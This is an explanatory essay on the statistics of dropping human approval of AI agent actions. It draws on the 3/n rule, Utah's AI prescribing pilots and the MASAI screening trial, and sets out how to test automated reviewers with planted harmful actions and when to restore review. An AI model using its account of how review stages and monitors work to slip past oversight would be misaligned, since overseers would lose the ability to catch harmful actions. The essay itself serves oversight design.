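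If each action has a probability p of being harmful, the chance that n actions in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 3/n, that chance is 5%. So after n harmless actions, one can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure.

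A company needs 30,000 actions without a harmful one to show that harmful actions are rarer than 1 in 10,000. An agent that takes 100 actions a day would need 300 working days to produce them. If one action turned out to be harmful, the company would need about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

The bound is the highest plausible rate, and the true rate may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds for caution in later decisions can backfire. After 500 clean actions, for example, the bound is 0.6%. If a harmful action costs $5,000, a company that treated the bound as its best estimate would expect to lose $30 per action and might pay for expensive reviews it didn't need. The paper recommends using all available information, which for an agent could include how the same model has performed elsewhere.

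A company also needs to count the harmful actions the agent proposes, including any that reviewers stop. While people still approve every action, an absence of damage shows only that the agent and its reviewers are safe together. If the company's experts would recognise only half of the harmful actions, 30,000 apparently clean actions show a rate of harmful proposals below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000.

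The experts also need a written definition of harm. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It labelled 45 actions safe in a cautious role and 87 in a pragmatic one. Human experts may agree more closely, but without a written definition, a company could get a clean record by choosing lenient experts.

If an automated reviewer will stay in place, testing it with planted harmful actions can greatly reduce the evidence needed to stop human review of each action. Suppose experts check 3,000 of the agent's proposed actions and find none harmful, which puts the rate of harmful proposals below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the automated reviewer also blocks all 30 planted harmful actions, so it probably misses fewer than one in ten. Together these results suggest, with at least 90% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions are harmful and get through. But planted actions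 may be easier to recognise than the agent's own mistakes.

### Why a clean record goes out of date

The 3/n rule requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. Agents often break both conditions.

A new model version can change the probability. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a system that scores mammograms for signs of cancer. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For cancers found between screenings, the two versions performed almost equally. An update can therefore improve performance in one area and leave it unchanged in another, or presumably make it worse.

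If a company changes its agent's model every 60 working days, it needs 500 actions a day to collect 30,000 on one version. Results from the old version are still some evidence about the new one, but the company should at least repeat its planted tests after each change.

A new mix of tasks causes a similar problem. Suppose 29,900 of the 30,000 clean actions were on test code and the other 100 touched live systems. For live systems, the record shows only that the rate of harm is below about 3%. Utah's change to Doctronic's agreement deals with this problem. The pilot originally moved to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications must reach 250 separately.

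The actions may not be independent either. If the 30,000 actions came from 300 sessions, and one misunderstanding tends to spoil a whole session, the company has closer to 300 independent trials. It could then only rule out a failure rate above about 1% of sessions.

The rule also puts an upper bound only on how often harm happens, not on how bad it is. After 30,000 clean actions, the average loss could still be as high as $0.50 per action if each harmful one costs $5,000, or $500 if each costs $5 million.

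### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a Utah company, began a pilot in which its AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

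To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The table shows what a record with no serious harm could prove at each stage. It also includes another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, which has stricter requirements of 98% and then 99% agreement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*.

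| Pilot and stage completed | Cases so far | Highest plausible rate of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval beforehand | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, review of every case afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| Legion, approval beforehand | 250 | 1.2% |
| Legion, review of every case afterwards | 1,250 | 0.24% |

These numbers are too small to show that serious harm is rare. Finding no serious harm among 500 patients would still be consistent with 60 cases if 10,000 people later used Nolla's system. The first 100 cases are also too few to check the agreement target precisely, since a system that agreed with physicians in 95 of them could have a true agreement rate as low as 89%. The first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks, so some patients' slower side effects could appear after the decision to advance.

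The monthly sample is good at finding common mistakes but poor at finding rare ones. A sample of 100 prescriptions has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake if 3% of prescriptions are wrong, but only about a 10% chance if one in 1,000 is wrong.

Most of the pilot's safety comes from limits on what the system may prescribe. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can order only low-risk topical treatments and must block or escalate cases that involve minors, pregnancy or severe acne. Doctors already know a great deal about these treatments, and that knowledge can make up for a short record. It helps less with the risk that the system mistakes another condition for acne.

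The order of the stages also suits this kind of treatment, because a physician who finds a mistake within a week can tell the patient to stop using a cream. A weekly review would be little use for a drug that can do permanent harm in a day. A severe adverse event or a critical system failure triggers an immediate return to full physician review. This rule is sensible for AI agents too, because it lets an organisation act on new evidence without first arguing about whether to restore the check.

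### One radiologist instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence on reducing human review. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to AI-supported screening (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

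In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in the riskier images, but radiologists were told to read each image before turning the marks on. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

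| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with no significant increase in false alarms. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that the new procedure misses fewer dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

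*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the plausible range is from 35% fewer to 18% more. The new procedure narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

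The researchers had calculated that they would need 100,000 women to test that limit. Even then, the rates imply only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. If a harmful action got through once in every 10,000 actions an agent took, each group would need about 900,000 actions to produce as many events. A company that sells agents could run such a trial by randomly assigning sessions to human approval or automated review, but few of its customers could.

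The researchers also checked safety while the study was under way. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first planned analysis of 80,033 women found no sign that cancer detection had declined. The result for interval cancers came later because the researchers had to follow the women for at least two years.

The MASAI trial is the best evidence here that better results are possible with less human review if people concentrate on the riskiest cases. The radiologists also had the software's scores and marks to help them, so the trial doesn't show that they did better because they were less tired. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports going from two reviewers to one but doesn't support removing the last reviewer.

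The result may not hold for other software either. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the benefits depend on the AI tool and how a clinic fits it into screening.

### A test for dropping the check

How much evidence a company needs depends on what a harmful action would cost. Combining the 3/n rule with the earlier break-even calculation gives:

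Clean actions needed = 3 × catch rate × loss from a harmful action ÷ cost of one approval

The table uses the earlier figures for a weak check (a 13.6% catch rate and a cost of $0.20 per approval). The company's assumed workload is 100 actions a day for each of its ten agents.

| Loss from a harmful action | Who bears it | Clean actions needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | The firm | 180 | Less than a day |
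| $5,000 | The firm | 10,200 | About two weeks |
| $55,000 | The firm and outsiders | 112,000 | About five months |
| $5 million | The firm or outsiders | 10.2 million | About 40 years |

These are cautious figures, since they treat the highest plausible rate of harm as the true one.

Making an action reversible is often quicker than proving that it rarely goes wrong. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, a mistaken deletion might cost $90 in time spent restoring them instead of $5,000. The company would then need to see 180 actions without a mistake, rather than 10,200, before it stopped reviewing each one. This works only if somebody notices the mistake within the 30 days.

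For actions that a person can undo, a company can remove approval in stages, as Utah does. It could start by carefully reviewing every action before approving it, then let actions run and review all of them within a day, and finally review only a random sample. Before each stage, it should write down how many clean actions it needs and what share of planted dangerous actions its remaining checks must catch. It should also list the events that would restore full approval, such as a new model, access to a new system or a serious mistake.

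A company should keep careful human approval for actions that are irreversible and could cause serious damage, such as transferring a large sum of money or deleting the only copy of a customer database. It will never have enough error-free cases of these actions to show that it can safely stop reviewing them. They should be few enough for people to read each request properly.

If outsiders would bear the loss, the firm should not be the only judge of the evidence. With the figures in the table, a firm that ignores outsiders' losses would stop checking after about 10,000 clean actions instead of the 112,000 or so it needs. Utah deals with this partly by making companies responsible for harm. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of AI Policy, 2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms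 of service. The state also requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

Even so, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot in April 2026, and said it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the company had to show consistent safety before that changed. The state has since set up a working group with the board, which now gives feedback on proposals before the state approves them.
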